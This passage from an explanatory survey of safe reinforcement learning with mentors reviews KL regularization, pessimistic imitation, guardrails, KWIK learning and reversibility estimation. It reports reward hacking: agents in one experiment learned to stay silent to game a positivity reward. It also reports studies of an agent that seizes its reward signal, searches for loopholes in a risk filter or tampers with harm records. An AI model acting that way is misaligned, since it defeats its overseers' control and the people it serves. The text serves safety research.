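To get more than imitation, one can give the agent a reward and penalize it for straying from an imitator, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At each step, one divides the agent's probability for the action it takes by the imitator's probability for the same action and takes the natural logarithm. The divergence is the expected sum of these logarithms over the run, in units of nats. If the agent is certain to take an action that the imitator would take 10% of the time, that step adds ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Taking an action that the imitator would never take makes the divergence infinite.

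Developers train language models with this penalty, called KL regularization, to keep them from exploiting flaws in the reward. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a 2024 paper published in conference proceedings in 2025, Cohen and colleagues argue that the penalty is unreliable if the imitator is a Bayesian model that predicts a trusted mentor's actions.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. Learning to predict the mentor keeps the divergence from the mentor to the imitator small, which mostly means that the imitator does not rule out actions the mentor takes. But safety requires that the agent take no actions the mentor would rule out. In the lever example, a Bayesian imitator averages over the cautious and the bold model, so it gives the red lever a probability of 10%. The divergence from an agent that always pulls red to this imitator is only 2.3 nats, even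 if the real mentor is cautious and the divergence from the agent to that mentor would be infinite.

More data would fix this example, but Cohen and colleagues prove that it does not fix the problem in general. As in the precedent theorem, the proof gives each mentor-model a copy, which here behaves identically until some new event and then pursues nearly the highest possible reward. If the change takes 20 extra bits to describe, the copies keep at least about a millionth of the imitator's belief. Once the event occurs, the agent can therefore pursue reward for the rest of the run, however long, while adding at most 20 bits (14 nats) of KL divergence from the imitator. The extra bits encode the event, the reward function, a number related to the target reward, and a fixed amount of code.

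Such copies protect the pessimistic agent, but here they make extreme behavior look slightly human, which a reward-seeking agent can exploit. The agent can also imitate without penalty until a suitable event occurs. The bound does not depend on the amount of training data, and simple new events keep occurring for an extremely long time.

The result is alarming only if nearly maximal reward is itself dangerous, for example because the surest way to get it is to seize control of the reward signal. Cohen and colleagues find this plausible for very capable agents and cite other work that supports it. They do not attribute the problem to KL divergence itself. If total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes) is limited instead, the only actions that become more likely are ones that maximize expected reward, even when the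 policy is compared with the real mentor.

### The silent teacher

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained agents to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral-8x7B, in its purely predictive form, played the student and also served as the imitator that the agent had to stay close to. After each reply from the student, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on another model's rating of how positive the reply was. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). Instead of the usual per-token penalty for diverging from the imitator, each agent had a limit of 10 or 20 nats of divergence for the whole conversation, because a constant penalty had proved hard to tune.

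The agents learned to say nothing. If the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and an empty reply counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. Starting this pattern uses most of the budget, but continuing it uses little because the imitator assigns silence a higher probability once the pattern has begun. Agents with a budget of 20 nats also switched from double to single spacing, which fit more rewards into the conversation. Agents with 10 nats stayed silent only part of the time.

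A separate language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts and chose the untrained teacher over the 10-nat agents 84.7% of the time and over the 20-nat agents 88.7%. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversation without changing the total divergence budget, the share of empty replies from the teacher stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20 nats, even though the divergence per token had halved. They advise developers to monitor the total divergence.

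A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behavior that the imitator would show once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. So the agents were probably further from the people who wrote the training data than from the model imitating them.

Cohen and colleagues caution that the experiment does not confirm that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward. Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian, and both it and the training were too weak to produce the failure in the theorem. The outcome was, in their words, bad but not catastrophic. The sample is also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because the agent had not learned to earn much reward.

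### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

The proposed remedy is to measure the agent's divergence from the 2021 imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability among its plausible mentor-models. If the true model is one of them, this probability is never higher than the mentor's. The agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the mentor, so any limit on the first also applies to the second. Pulling the red lever makes the divergence from the imitator infinite as long as the cautious model remains plausible. Cohen and colleagues sum up the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

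The agent may again need to ask for help, because the lowest probabilities may add up to much less than 1 and there may be no complete policy within the budget. It must then be free to choose no action, and ideally a human acts instead. Cohen and colleagues cite the bound on the cubes of the asking probability as encouraging, but the proof covers an agent that only imitates. They do not extend it to an agent that seeks reward and so chooses which unfamiliar situations it enters.

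They could not test the remedy, since nobody knows how to approximate this imitator well. They suggest that training several models and comparing their predictions may be a start, but hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the plausible alternatives. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) gives a related rule for a fixed set of generative models. The rule draws an output from a randomly chosen model, accepts it with a probability that depends on the lowest probabilities the models assign, and abstains after too many rejections. In its strictest form, with a single attempt, it is the imitator's rule, except that it abstains instead of asking a question. Further attempts make abstention rarer, but they can make an output more likely than it is under any of the models. With the two lever models and five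 attempts, the program would abstain only 0.03% of the time but would wait on about 25% of steps, more than under either model.

### Beyond what the mentor could do

In a forum discussion of the 2024 paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another answered that anyone who can extend past rewards to a new situation can probably extend "normal behavior" to it too. The reply was that rewards extend further than normal behavior does, since a person could reasonably reward an AI for curing malaria even if none of the steps resembled anything that person might do.

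The objection matters even for ordinary tasks. Suppose the agent knows that the mentor is bold and the machine is sturdy. Each deliberate red pull uses ln 5, or 1.6 nats, so a lifetime budget of 10 nats allows six of them. Spreading the budget thinly gains more in total, but the average gain per step still goes to zero as the run gets longer. Cohen and colleagues concede that their proposal does not offer a way to reach the best possible performance, and they aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

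In 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen went back to an agent that maximizes reward and does not have to resemble its mentors. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, so an agent used to high rewards could lose much more than it could gain by trying something new. Suppose L is 99, the green lever reliably gives ½, and the red lever gives either 1 or −99 at every step from then on. The agent pulls red only if it assigns the bad outcome a probability below 0.5%. It also hands over to a mentor whenever the expected value of its best plan is −1 or lower. If a plan would otherwise give a reward of 1, its expected value falls to −1 when the risk of −99 reaches 2%.

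Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent's own plans are never the first to cause an event that a sufficiently short program can recognize. Unlike the bound for the pessimistic agent, theirs does not weaken as the true environment becomes more complex.

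## What Bayesian inference costs and what it assumes

Kosoy's regret bound, the precedent theorem and the limit on the imitator's questions all concern agents that can calculate a posterior. Researchers keep using Bayes' rule because it turns the vague question of whether an agent has seen enough to act alone into a number. The robot in the room with two doors compares its risk of Hell with 1%. Mentee calculates how many bits it expects to learn from its mentor, and the imitator asks a question with whatever probability its models leave unassigned. An agent can calculate these numbers without having met the danger or seen the same state twice. Several of the proofs also use the prior's finite uncertainty to show that the questions become rarer.

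The Bayesian approach requires a prior that contains or approximates the truth and a posterior that the agent can at least approximate. Plaut and colleagues call these requirements "tricky" in their 2024 paper. A finite list of possible worlds meets both, but they consider such a list unrealistic in many settings. The agent must also plan with its posterior, which can be harder than updating it. If the agent considers every computable world, no program can calculate the posterior.

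### When the truth is missing

If the prior excludes the true hypothesis, more data can make the agent more confident in a false one. Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent observations, the posterior then concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence (relative entropy) from the truth. These hypotheses predict the data best on average, but acting on them may be dangerous.

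Suppose that pulling the red lever breaks 1% of machines of a certain kind. The agent has records of 500 pulls on different machines, five of which ended in a breakdown, and it considers only two hypotheses, a risk of 0.01% per pull and a risk of 10%. The first is 100 times too low and the second is 10 times too high. Yet the records favor the first by more than 40 million to one, because a risk of 10% predicts about 50 breakdowns and fits the 495 uneventful pulls badly. If the agent started with even odds, planning for the worst plausible case would help only if it counted a hypothesis with a probability of about 1 in 40 million as plausible. Otherwise it would expect one breakdown in 10,000 pulls and would probably cause one within the first hundred.

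A longer list of hypotheses is more likely to include the truth, but no list describes the real world in full detail. Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a different remedy, infra-Bayesianism, in a series of forum posts that began in 2020. In their theory, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, such as "the red lever breaks between 0% and 2% of machines", and the agent judges a plan by the worst distribution in the set. The true risk of 1% fits this hypothesis, even though the agent has never considered that figure or why some machines break. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy prove regret bounds for agents that learn with such hypotheses. They measure regret against what the true hypothesis guarantees in the worst case, so the bounds guarantee little if that hypothesis is vague.

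Infra-Bayesianism does not make the calculations easier. An ordinary hypothesis is the special case of a set with one member, so the general problem is at least as hard as before, and Appel and Kosoy do not address computational efficiency in the 2025 paper. Infra-Bayesianism does not remove traps either. The two worlds of Heaven or Hell are also infra-Bayesian hypotheses, and the robot still cannot tell the doors apart without help.

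### Ten states, two actions and 10^20 worlds

Suppose an agent knows that its environment has 10 states and 2 actions, and that each action in each state always has the same result, but not what those results are. There are 20 state-action pairs, and each can lead to any of the 10 states, so there are 10^20 possible worlds. Applied directly, Bayes' rule requires the agent to check every world against what it has just seen and add up the probabilities of those that remain. At a billion worlds per second, a single update would take about 3,200 years. With 100 states, there are 10^400 worlds. If the hypotheses have continuous parameters, such as the friction of a floor, the sum becomes an integral, which rarely has an exact solution.

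A convenient prior avoids this problem. If the agent treats each combination of state and action separately and gives each destination a 10% chance, it can store all its beliefs in a table with 20 rows and 10 columns. When it takes the first action in state 3 and arrives in state 7, it sets the matching row to 100% for state 7. This update rules out 90% of the remaining worlds. If the results are partly random, the agent can keep counts in a table of the same size.

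However, with this prior the agent learns nothing about one state from its experience in another. A robot that had learned to avoid one wet staircase would have to learn to avoid the next one separately. The prior also works badly with Kosoy's kind of mentor, because whether a sane advisor avoids an action depends on everything that can follow from it. If the advisor refuses to enter state 7, the agent learns something about several rows of the table jointly, so it can no longer keep its beliefs about each row separate.

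### Planning with the posterior

Planning stays hard even when the update takes little computation. An agent that knew its world could find the best policy for 10 states almost instantly, but one that doesn't must consider what each action would teach it and how it would use that knowledge later. The best action in a state therefore depends on which rows of the table the agent has already filled in. Each of the 20 rows is either unknown or has one of 10 values, so there are 11^20, or about 7 × 10^20, states of knowledge.

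The agent can plan only a few steps ahead, but each step multiplies the number of possible futures by up to 20, giving up to 64 million after six steps and about 10^26 after twenty. A short plan also misses any trap that takes effect after the plan ends. Posterior sampling avoids the problem by planning for one world at a time, but then the agent needs the extra check, as Kosoy's does.

Cohen and Hutter's planning procedure for the pessimistic agent goes through every possible history up to a horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. If there are two actions and only two possible results of each, there are 4^459, or about 10^276, histories. The procedure also picks the worst model again at every step, whereas the agent's definition fixes one model for the whole plan, so the procedure is, if anything, more pessimistic than the agent in the theorems.

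### Worlds described by programs

If the agent considers every computable world, its hypotheses are programs, and some programs run forever without producing a prediction. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all the programs that do this. If the agent runs every program for longer and longer, its estimates of the posterior will converge to the right values, but it can never tell how far off they still are.

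Limits on time and memory remove this obstacle, because the agent can stop any program that exceeds them. The agent still faces an infinite sum, but Cohen and Hutter show that it does not need the exact value. Their procedure takes the models in descending order of prior probability and multiplies each prior by the probability that the model gave to the history so far. This product can never exceed the prior, so the agent can bound how much the unchecked models could matter. It stops when it is certain which models are among the most probable.

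The search takes longer as the run goes on. If every step includes one unpredictable coin flip, the true model's product of prior and likelihood halves at each step, so the agent must go further down the list before it can be sure that no unchecked model outranks the true one. If the prior halves for every extra bit of description, the number of models to check roughly doubles at every step. Cohen and Hutter accept that their agent is tractable only with a very simple set of models.

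### What each result assumes

The Bayesian results about mentors deal with these difficulties in different ways, and some do not try to make the agent computable.

| Agent | Where the truth must be | What limits the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's delegating agent | A finite list of worlds paired with advisors | A short list, and planning for one world at a time |
| Mindermann and colleagues' questioner | A set of reward functions, a million in most experiments | A finite list and a known training environment |
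| Mentee | A countable set of worlds and one of mentor policies | Nothing in the theorem; separate beliefs about each cell and six-step plans in the experiment |
| Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent | A countable set of worlds and one of mentor policies | Nothing, unless the models are very simple |
| The imitator | A countable list of mentor policies | No planning, because it does not predict the effects of its actions |

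According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy's posterior is tractable because she makes a strong assumption, that the number of hypotheses is finite. This assumption also matters for her regret bound. For 10^20 worlds, the constant in the bound would exceed 10^30, and the bound would give no guarantee for runs shorter than about 10^120 steps.

The grid in Mentee's experiment had 100 cells with four possible contents each, which gives about 10^60 layouts, but a convenient prior let the agents update their beliefs one cell at a time. The imitator does no planning, but it still has to find the plausible mentor-models on a list that may be infinite.

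### Approximate posteriors

Practical Bayesian methods mostly approximate the posterior. Some do this by drawing samples, as in Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves at random between hypotheses so that, in the long run, it spends time at each in proportion to its posterior probability. Each move compares only two hypotheses, so MCMC does not need the sum over all of them. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns agents that infer rewards from behavior, notes that MCMC can sample from the true posterior but scales poorly to problems with many unknowns. A posterior can also have several separate peaks, as *Generalized Bayesian deep reinforcement learning* (2024) warns for world-models built from neural networks. A sampler may then stay near the peak where it started.

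Sampling also normally requires the likelihood, the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data. Some neural networks can simulate outcomes but cannot calculate this probability. To handle such networks, the 2024 method replaces the likelihood with a score for how well a model's forecasts fit each new observation. The result is a "generalized" posterior, so theorems about the exact posterior do not automatically apply.

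Variational methods choose a simple family of distributions and search for the member closest to the posterior. They are much faster than MCMC, but they can make an agent far too confident. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a 2021 method by Chan and van der Schaar, which ties the agent's beliefs about the reward to a single estimate of each action's value. This leaves out the uncertainty about the best policy and makes the posterior much too narrow. The paper's own method, from 2026, represents uncertainty about these values directly. An overconfident agent with a mentor would stop asking for help too soon.

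An ensemble is a cruder substitute for a posterior. Developers train several networks from different random starting points and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty, but the networks may all make the same error in an unfamiliar situation. Bengio and colleagues expect more from amortized inference, in which developers train a neural network in advance to estimate posterior probabilities. The training takes a lot of computation, but each estimate is then fast enough to use while an agent is running.

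### Which steps of the proofs survive

Whether a safety proof still holds under approximate inference depends on the kind of error. The precedent theorem relies on the agent continuing to consider one hypothesis, the copy of the true world that stops giving reward after the event E. If an approximation never gives this copy less than half its exact probability, the bound on the chance of failure at most doubles, for example from 5% to 10%. Underestimating the copy's probability by a factor of k multiplies the bound by k, and the designer can compensate by letting the agent disregard a smaller share of its beliefs. If the approximation also never gives any hypothesis more than k times its exact probability, the main steps of the performance proof seem to hold too, because hypotheses that fade from the exact posterior also fade from the approximate one.

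Few practical methods offer a guarantee of this kind. They usually aim for a small total error, and the copy is so improbable that leaving it out barely changes that total. In the example with a β of 0.99995, the agent must keep a copy to which it may assign a probability of only 0.005%. An approximation could be 99.99% accurate overall and still leave that copy out. A sampler would need about 60,000 independent draws to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. For an event that takes 20 bits to describe, with the same prior on the true world, the sampler would need about 600 million draws.

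Kosoy's agent needs less precision because it drops every hypothesis below its threshold. But it never restores a dropped hypothesis, so a single estimate that wrongly puts the true hypothesis below the threshold removes it for good. Her limit on the number of delegations also relies on the advisor's choices reducing the agent's uncertainty on average, which holds for exact updates but may not hold for approximate ones.

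Cohen and Hutter's agent is intractable, but they argue that approximations of pessimism may preserve its results in practice, and perhaps even in theory. They write that when researchers find good heuristics for Bayesian reasoning, "that rising tide will lift this boat". This is plausible for performance, since better predictions should help the agent match its mentor. It is less convincing for safety, because people tend to choose heuristics for their predictive accuracy, and a hypothesis about something that has never happened adds almost nothing to accuracy until it happens.

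### A veto for the most worried theory

Bengio and colleagues want to run their guardrail, a safety filter for an agent's actions, on approximate posteriors. They illustrate the problem with averaging through a committee whose members hold equally plausible theories, one of which is correct. If one member in ten is certain of a disaster and the others see no danger, the average estimate of the risk is 10%. To be sure of not underestimating the risk, the committee has to use the estimate of its most worried member.

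Real theories are not equally plausible, so the guardrail keeps only those that pass the imitator's plausibility test, with a threshold α. Let P be the prior of the true theory. If α is less than δP, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of every action at every step is at most the highest risk that any kept theory predicts. This holds even if earlier actions influence what the system observes. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent observations, based on the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted risk. This bound holds only after some unknown number of observations.

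The experiment with exploding rewards had 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at first. A 95% guarantee would require an α below about 0.00005, which would make the guardrail overcautious. With a larger α, the guardrail's estimates were at least as high as the true risk far more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the safer actions. When an action had a 50% risk of causing an explosion, the estimate was usually too low. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory failed often if it allowed a 10% risk per action, because 25 such actions in a row have a 93% chance of causing an explosion.

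The experiment does not show how the guardrail would perform with an approximate posterior, because it used 1,024 theories, which a computer can update exactly, and the true theory was always among them. Bengio and colleagues list this question among their open problems. They say that approximating the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. A full theory of the world may also be too large to work with, so they would like bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong.

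Another question is how to prevent the agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimates. A low average error rate gives little protection against an agent that searches for errors. Suppose a network wrongly clears one dangerous action in a thousand. If the agent proposes a single dangerous action, the network will almost certainly block it, but an agent that searches through 10,000 dangerous actions will find about ten that pass.

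The method offers some protection if the agent tries to tamper with the records of harm. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and another when someone records it. As long as the records are correct, no evidence can distinguish the two theories, and with a small enough α the guardrail probably keeps both. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. As with the copies in the precedent theorem, this works only if the approximation keeps a theory that has not yet affected the predictions.

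*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) includes this kind of guardrail in its proposal for a "Scientist AI", a system designed to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Because it is hard to state unambiguously what an AI must not do, the guardrail would consider every plausible interpretation of a safety rule and block an agent's action if the probability of violating any of them exceeded a threshold. The paper does not promise complete safety. It uses aviation as a model, where the standard is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but acknowledges that nobody can yet quantify the risks of AI so precisely. To meet a standard like that, an approximate posterior would have to be reliable about extremely improbable hypotheses, where current methods are weakest.

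The guardrail does not need a mentor, but a mentor could take over whenever the guardrail blocks an action. Bengio and colleagues have not proved a bound for this combination.

Plaut and colleagues avoided Bayesian methods in the 2024 paper because of the computation required, but they think it "premature to abandon those ideas entirely". They mention Bayesian inference as a possible alternative to their assumption that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Their algorithm still requires a lot of computation, even without a posterior over worlds, because it keeps a weight for every policy in a large set.

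## Early approaches without a posterior, 2008 to 2021

In 2024, Plaut and colleagues knew of only two earlier papers that treat irreversible errors theoretically without Bayesian inference. In the first, from 2019, the agent can request trial runs. In the second, from 2021, the agent estimates from experience which actions it can undo. A framework from 2008 does not address irreversible errors, but it precisely defines what it means for a learner to recognize when it does not know something.

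### "I don't know" as an answer

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, describe a learner that receives inputs one at a time and has to give the output of an unknown function for each. It knows a class of functions that contains the right one, but an adversary picks the function and every input. The learner may answer "I don't know", and only then does it see the correct output, possibly with noise. A KWIK learner (the name comes from the title) has to meet two conditions:

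- With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction in the whole run is within ε of the correct output. A single worse prediction makes the run a failure.
- The number of "I don't know" answers stays below a bound that may depend on ε, δ and the class of functions, but not on the length of the run.

A learner that never guesses can end up saying "I don't know" far more often than a guessing learner would make errors. Suppose the correct output is "yes" only if certain conditions on a list of n all hold, and the learner has to find out which conditions count. A learner that guesses "no" whenever it is unsure makes at most n + 1 errors. A KWIK learner may have to answer "I don't know" about 2^(n/2) times, up to a constant factor, because a "no" rarely reveals which condition failed. For 40 conditions, that is at most 41 errors compared with about a million "I don't know" answers.

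In other cases the loss is small. Li and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly travels to the same place by one of three paths. Each segment of a path has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them. The true weights, which the agent does not know, are 1, 2 and 0. The agent first takes the path with the fewest segments, which costs 13, and finds that a segment with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 also fit these observations, but an agent that settled on them would expect both other paths to cost 14. It would stay on the first path forever and never discover that one of the others costs 12.

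A KWIK learner instead works out which costs the observations determine, even while the weights are unknown. A segment with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 2, the difference between the costs of the two segments it has seen, so the second path costs 14. The third path has segments with features (0, 0, 1), which no combination of the known segments produces, so the learner outputs "I don't know". The agent tries this path, finds that these segments cost nothing, and can then calculate every cost. With d features and no noise, the agent takes a path that is not the cheapest at most d times. The learner needs no prior because it never judges which of the remaining weights are more probable.

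### Who answers the question

The agent learns the cost of an unknown path by taking it. Li and colleagues have it provisionally assume that the cost is zero, which they call "a safe thing to assume" because it encourages the agent to explore. This is safe if the worst outcome is an expensive trip. If the path crossed a rotten bridge, the agent would answer "I don't know" once, well within its bound on such answers, and then fall through the bridge.

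The framework grew out of reinforcement-learning algorithms that explore in this way. One of them, R-max, tracks which transition probabilities it has estimated accurately and steers the agent toward the states where it needs more experience. To estimate a probability to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the simplest method in the paper needs 738 observations. An agent can't use this method to learn how often a lever breaks the only machine, because the observations end once the machine breaks.

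The definition of KWIK learning doesn't specify who supplies the missing answer, so a mentor could do it. *Reliable prediction*, a forum post, considers KWIK learning for a system that predicts a person's answers when its predictions are reliable and otherwise gathers more training data. Suppose a mentor always takes the same action in the same state, and the agent knows a list of N policies that includes the mentor's. The agent can keep every policy that fits the answers so far, act when these policies agree, and ask the mentor when they don't. It then always acts as the mentor would, and it asks at most N − 1 times because each question removes at least one policy. This rule is close to that of the 2021 imitator, but it uses a plain list instead of probabilities.

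With 100 states and two actions, the full list has about 10^30 policies, which makes it as unmanageable as many Bayesian priors. The agent would do better to ask the mentor once in each state and remember the answer, which takes at most 100 questions. But if it never sees the same state twice, it has to ask at every step.

Noise is a further problem because the guarantee then allows every prediction to be off by up to ε. If the predictions are risks of catastrophe, even an error of 1/T at each of T steps is too much. The simplest method needs more than T² observations to estimate even one risk that precisely with 95% confidence, but the run has only T steps.

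Li and colleagues also assume realizability. If the true function is missing from the class, the bound on "I don't know" answers must still hold, but the predictions no longer have to be accurate, so the learner may stop answering "I don't know" and make wrong predictions. If the learner rules out every function in the class, this reveals that the class was incomplete, but the learner may make a fatal prediction before then. Li and colleagues leave learning without realizability as an open problem.

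### Trial runs on request

Standard regret bounds for MDPs grow with the diameter, which is the average number of steps the best route takes between the two states that are hardest to connect. In an environment with a trap, the diameter is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee. *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019) therefore gives the agent a source of outside information. The agent can request a roll-out, which is a trial run of a policy it specifies, starting from its current state. It sees where the trial run leads without leaving that state. At the two unmarked doors, the robot could request a roll-out of "go left", see whether it ends in Heaven or Hell, and choose its door accordingly.

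A roll-out shows the agent what would happen under a given policy, but not what to do, as a mentor would. Whoever supplies the roll-outs does not need to know a good policy, but the agent has to think of the policies worth trying. Someone also has to be able to carry out the trial. For a spacecraft this probably means a simulator, and a trial operation on a patient cannot be undone.

The algorithm requests roll-outs only when needed. In a large class of multichain MDPs, its regret after T steps is of order √T, and its roll-outs total only about log T steps. Ignoring constants, a run of a million steps would lose 1,000 units of reward and use 14 roll-out steps. Maillard and colleagues also report that it beat R-max and UCRL, another standard algorithm, on small grid worlds. Neither normally has access to roll-outs, so the comparison mostly shows that roll-outs help.

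### What γ* does to the bound

The bound depends on γ*, a parameter of the environment that, according to Plaut and colleagues, roughly captures how bad an irreversible action can be. They point out that, because of γ*, both the regret bound and the number of roll-outs are linear in the worst case.

This is compatible with regret of order √T, which describes how regret grows within a single environment. There, γ* stays fixed as the run gets longer, so the average loss per step goes to zero. A worst-case guarantee has to hold for every environment, including one that an adversary picks after learning T. Take a simplified bound of C√T, where C is larger in environments with worse irreversible actions. Over a million steps, the bound is 10,000 if C is 10. If C is 1,000, the bound is a million, which even an agent that earned nothing would satisfy. For a longer run, the adversary picks an environment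 with a larger C, and the bound again equals T. A limit of C log T on the trial steps fails in the same way, since over a million steps it reaches a million when C is about 72,000.

The guarantee is therefore weakest where the traps are worst, and a designer needs it most there. The agent may do better than its bound, since a single roll-out is enough to settle the choice between Heaven and Hell, but the theorem does not establish that additional safety.

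The theorem also requires a finite number of states, as Kosoy's does. Plaut and colleagues (2025) observe that an agent in a finite environment can ask about every state if the run is long enough, and that the regret bound of Maillard and colleagues grows in proportion to the number of states. A robot with 30 on-off sensors has about a billion possible readings, and each additional sensor doubles that number. A robot with a camera would almost never see exactly the same image twice.

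### Which came first?

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) uses the order in which states occur to find out which actions an agent can undo, without a mentor or any other outside help. In any record of the two-lever machine, for example, the broken state comes after the working one. If the machine is sturdy, though, running fast can come before or after running slowly.

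They define an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability, over all policies, that the agent ever returns to the state in which it took the action. An action is reversible if this is 1 and irreversible if it is 0. Calculating this directly would require finding the best way back from every state, so they estimate something simpler. They pick at random one occurrence of each of two states in the same record and note which comes later. If the agent moves freely between the two states, each comes later about half the time. If there is no way back from the second to the first, the first never comes later. The action's score is the probability that the original state comes later than the state the action led to.

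Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that this score is always at least half the probability that the agent, following its current policy, returns to the state it was in. A score near zero therefore means that the agent rarely returns. In one case of the proof, the agent visits both states only a limited number of times, and if its probability of returning is α, the score is at least α/(1 + α), which is never below α/2.

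An agent may rarely return to a state only because it never tries to, just as a commuter who always buys coffee before boarding the train could do these in the other order. Grinsztajn and colleagues therefore assume an agent that keeps learning and acts with some randomness. If it takes every action with probability at least ρ in every state, any action that it could undo within K steps scores at least ρ^K/2. This minimum can be very low. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which a warehouse keeper pushes boxes but cannot pull them, the paper shows a push that takes at least 17 moves to undo. For a keeper who picks among four directions at random, the guaranteed minimum score is about 3 in 100 billion. The cutoffs in most of the experiments correspond to scores between 0.1 and 0.3, so they are based on experience rather than on the theorem.

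### A penalty and a filter

A neural network learns the scores by predicting which of two observations came first. The network receives each pair in shuffled order, taken from nearby moments in a record. Grinsztajn and colleagues use the scores in two ways. Reversibility-aware exploration (RAE) subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an action looks too hard to reverse, so the agent may still take it if the reward outweighs the penalty. Reversibility-aware control (RAC) rejects any action whose score is below a threshold and draws another from the agent's policy.

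In a task where a cart has to keep a pole upright, an agent that received the RAE penalty and no other reward learned to balance the pole for 200 steps, the maximum. On 1,000 Sokoban levels, an agent with the penalty consistently solved every level and clearly outperformed the same agent without it.

To test RAC, the limit on the pole task was raised to 50,000 steps. An agent that acted at random, with RAC rejecting bad actions, reached scores that the paper calls "seemingly infinite", while two agents trained on reward reached at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. In another test, an agent had to cross a small park where every step on the grass spoiled it permanently. With RAC, the agent spoiled no grass during training, averaged over 10 runs, but it learned to reach its goal more slowly.

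That last result looks like the safe learning that the mentor theorems aim for, but the filter had already learned from records of an agent that moved at random and so did not avoid the grass. For the longer pole task, the records covered 100,000 random attempts that lasted 20 steps on average, so nearly all of them must have ended in failure. Collecting such records is only acceptable where those failures can be tolerated. An agent can also learn the scores while it acts, but then it has to spoil some grass itself to learn that grass does not recover.

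The score also barely reflects small risks. Suppose a footbridge has a 1% chance of collapsing on each crossing. The agent gets back the other 99% of the time, so the crossing scores only about 1% less than a safe one and easily passes a threshold of 0.2. But over a hundred crossings, the chance of a collapse is 63%.

The score also doesn't distinguish good irreversible steps from bad ones. Both doors in the robot's room lock behind it, so a perfect filter would block Heaven along with Hell. Grinsztajn and colleagues acknowledge that an irreversible step can be beneficial, and RAE allows for this, but the robot would have to go through a door to find out whether the reward outweighs the penalty. A visible clock would also make every action look irreversible, because the network could always identify which of two observations came first.

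*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes the method for comparing only moments within a fixed window and for using a single threshold everywhere. The window in the Sokoban experiment was 15 steps, too short to cover the way back from the push that takes 17 moves to undo. The short window did little harm there, since Grinsztajn and colleagues saw identical performance with windows of up to 120 steps. The threshold seems the more serious problem. Grinsztajn and colleagues acknowledge that a low threshold can miss irreversible actions and a high one can keep the agent from learning its task.

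If every available action falls below the threshold, RAC has no action to draw and nobody to ask. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes an agent that uses a similar classifier to check whether its current state is irreversible. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove no regret bound for RAC. Their theorem concerns the score and does not limit how many irreversible errors the agent makes or how much reward it gives up by being careful.

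### What takes the place of the posterior

| Approach | In place of a posterior | Source of new information | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The functions that still fit the observations | The correct output, which an agent on its own gets by trying | Protection from a fatal trial |
| Maillard and colleagues | Trial runs of chosen policies | Whoever can carry out a roll-out | Infinite state spaces, and a sublinear bound in the worst case |
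| Grinsztajn and colleagues | A learned estimate of which state comes first | Records of earlier behavior, including its errors | A mentor, a regret bound, and the difference between Heaven and Hell |

Grinsztajn and colleagues' method extends to states the agent has never seen, because a neural network gives similar scores to similar observations, but their theorem doesn't establish how reliable the scores are there. The KWIK learner for path costs can also predict the cost of a segment it has never seen, and it can prove the prediction right because costs are weighted sums of features. Without such an exact formula, an agent needs a weaker assumption about how much one state reveals about another. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which limits how much worse the mentor's action can be when the agent uses it in a similar state.

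## Asking for help in unfamiliar situations, 2024 to 2025

Plaut and colleagues published a paper on avoiding catastrophe in 2024, and its final version appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025. Its central assumption is local generalization, which they illustrate with a doctor reading an X-ray. If the doctor can safely ignore a 3 mm spot, they can probably ignore a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and position. Given this assumption and a mentor whose policy is not too complicated, the paper proves that an agent can become almost as safe as its mentor while asking for help less and less often. As far as Plaut and colleagues know, no earlier algorithm had a formal guarantee of avoiding catastrophe without Bayesian inference.

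### Payoffs that the agent never sees

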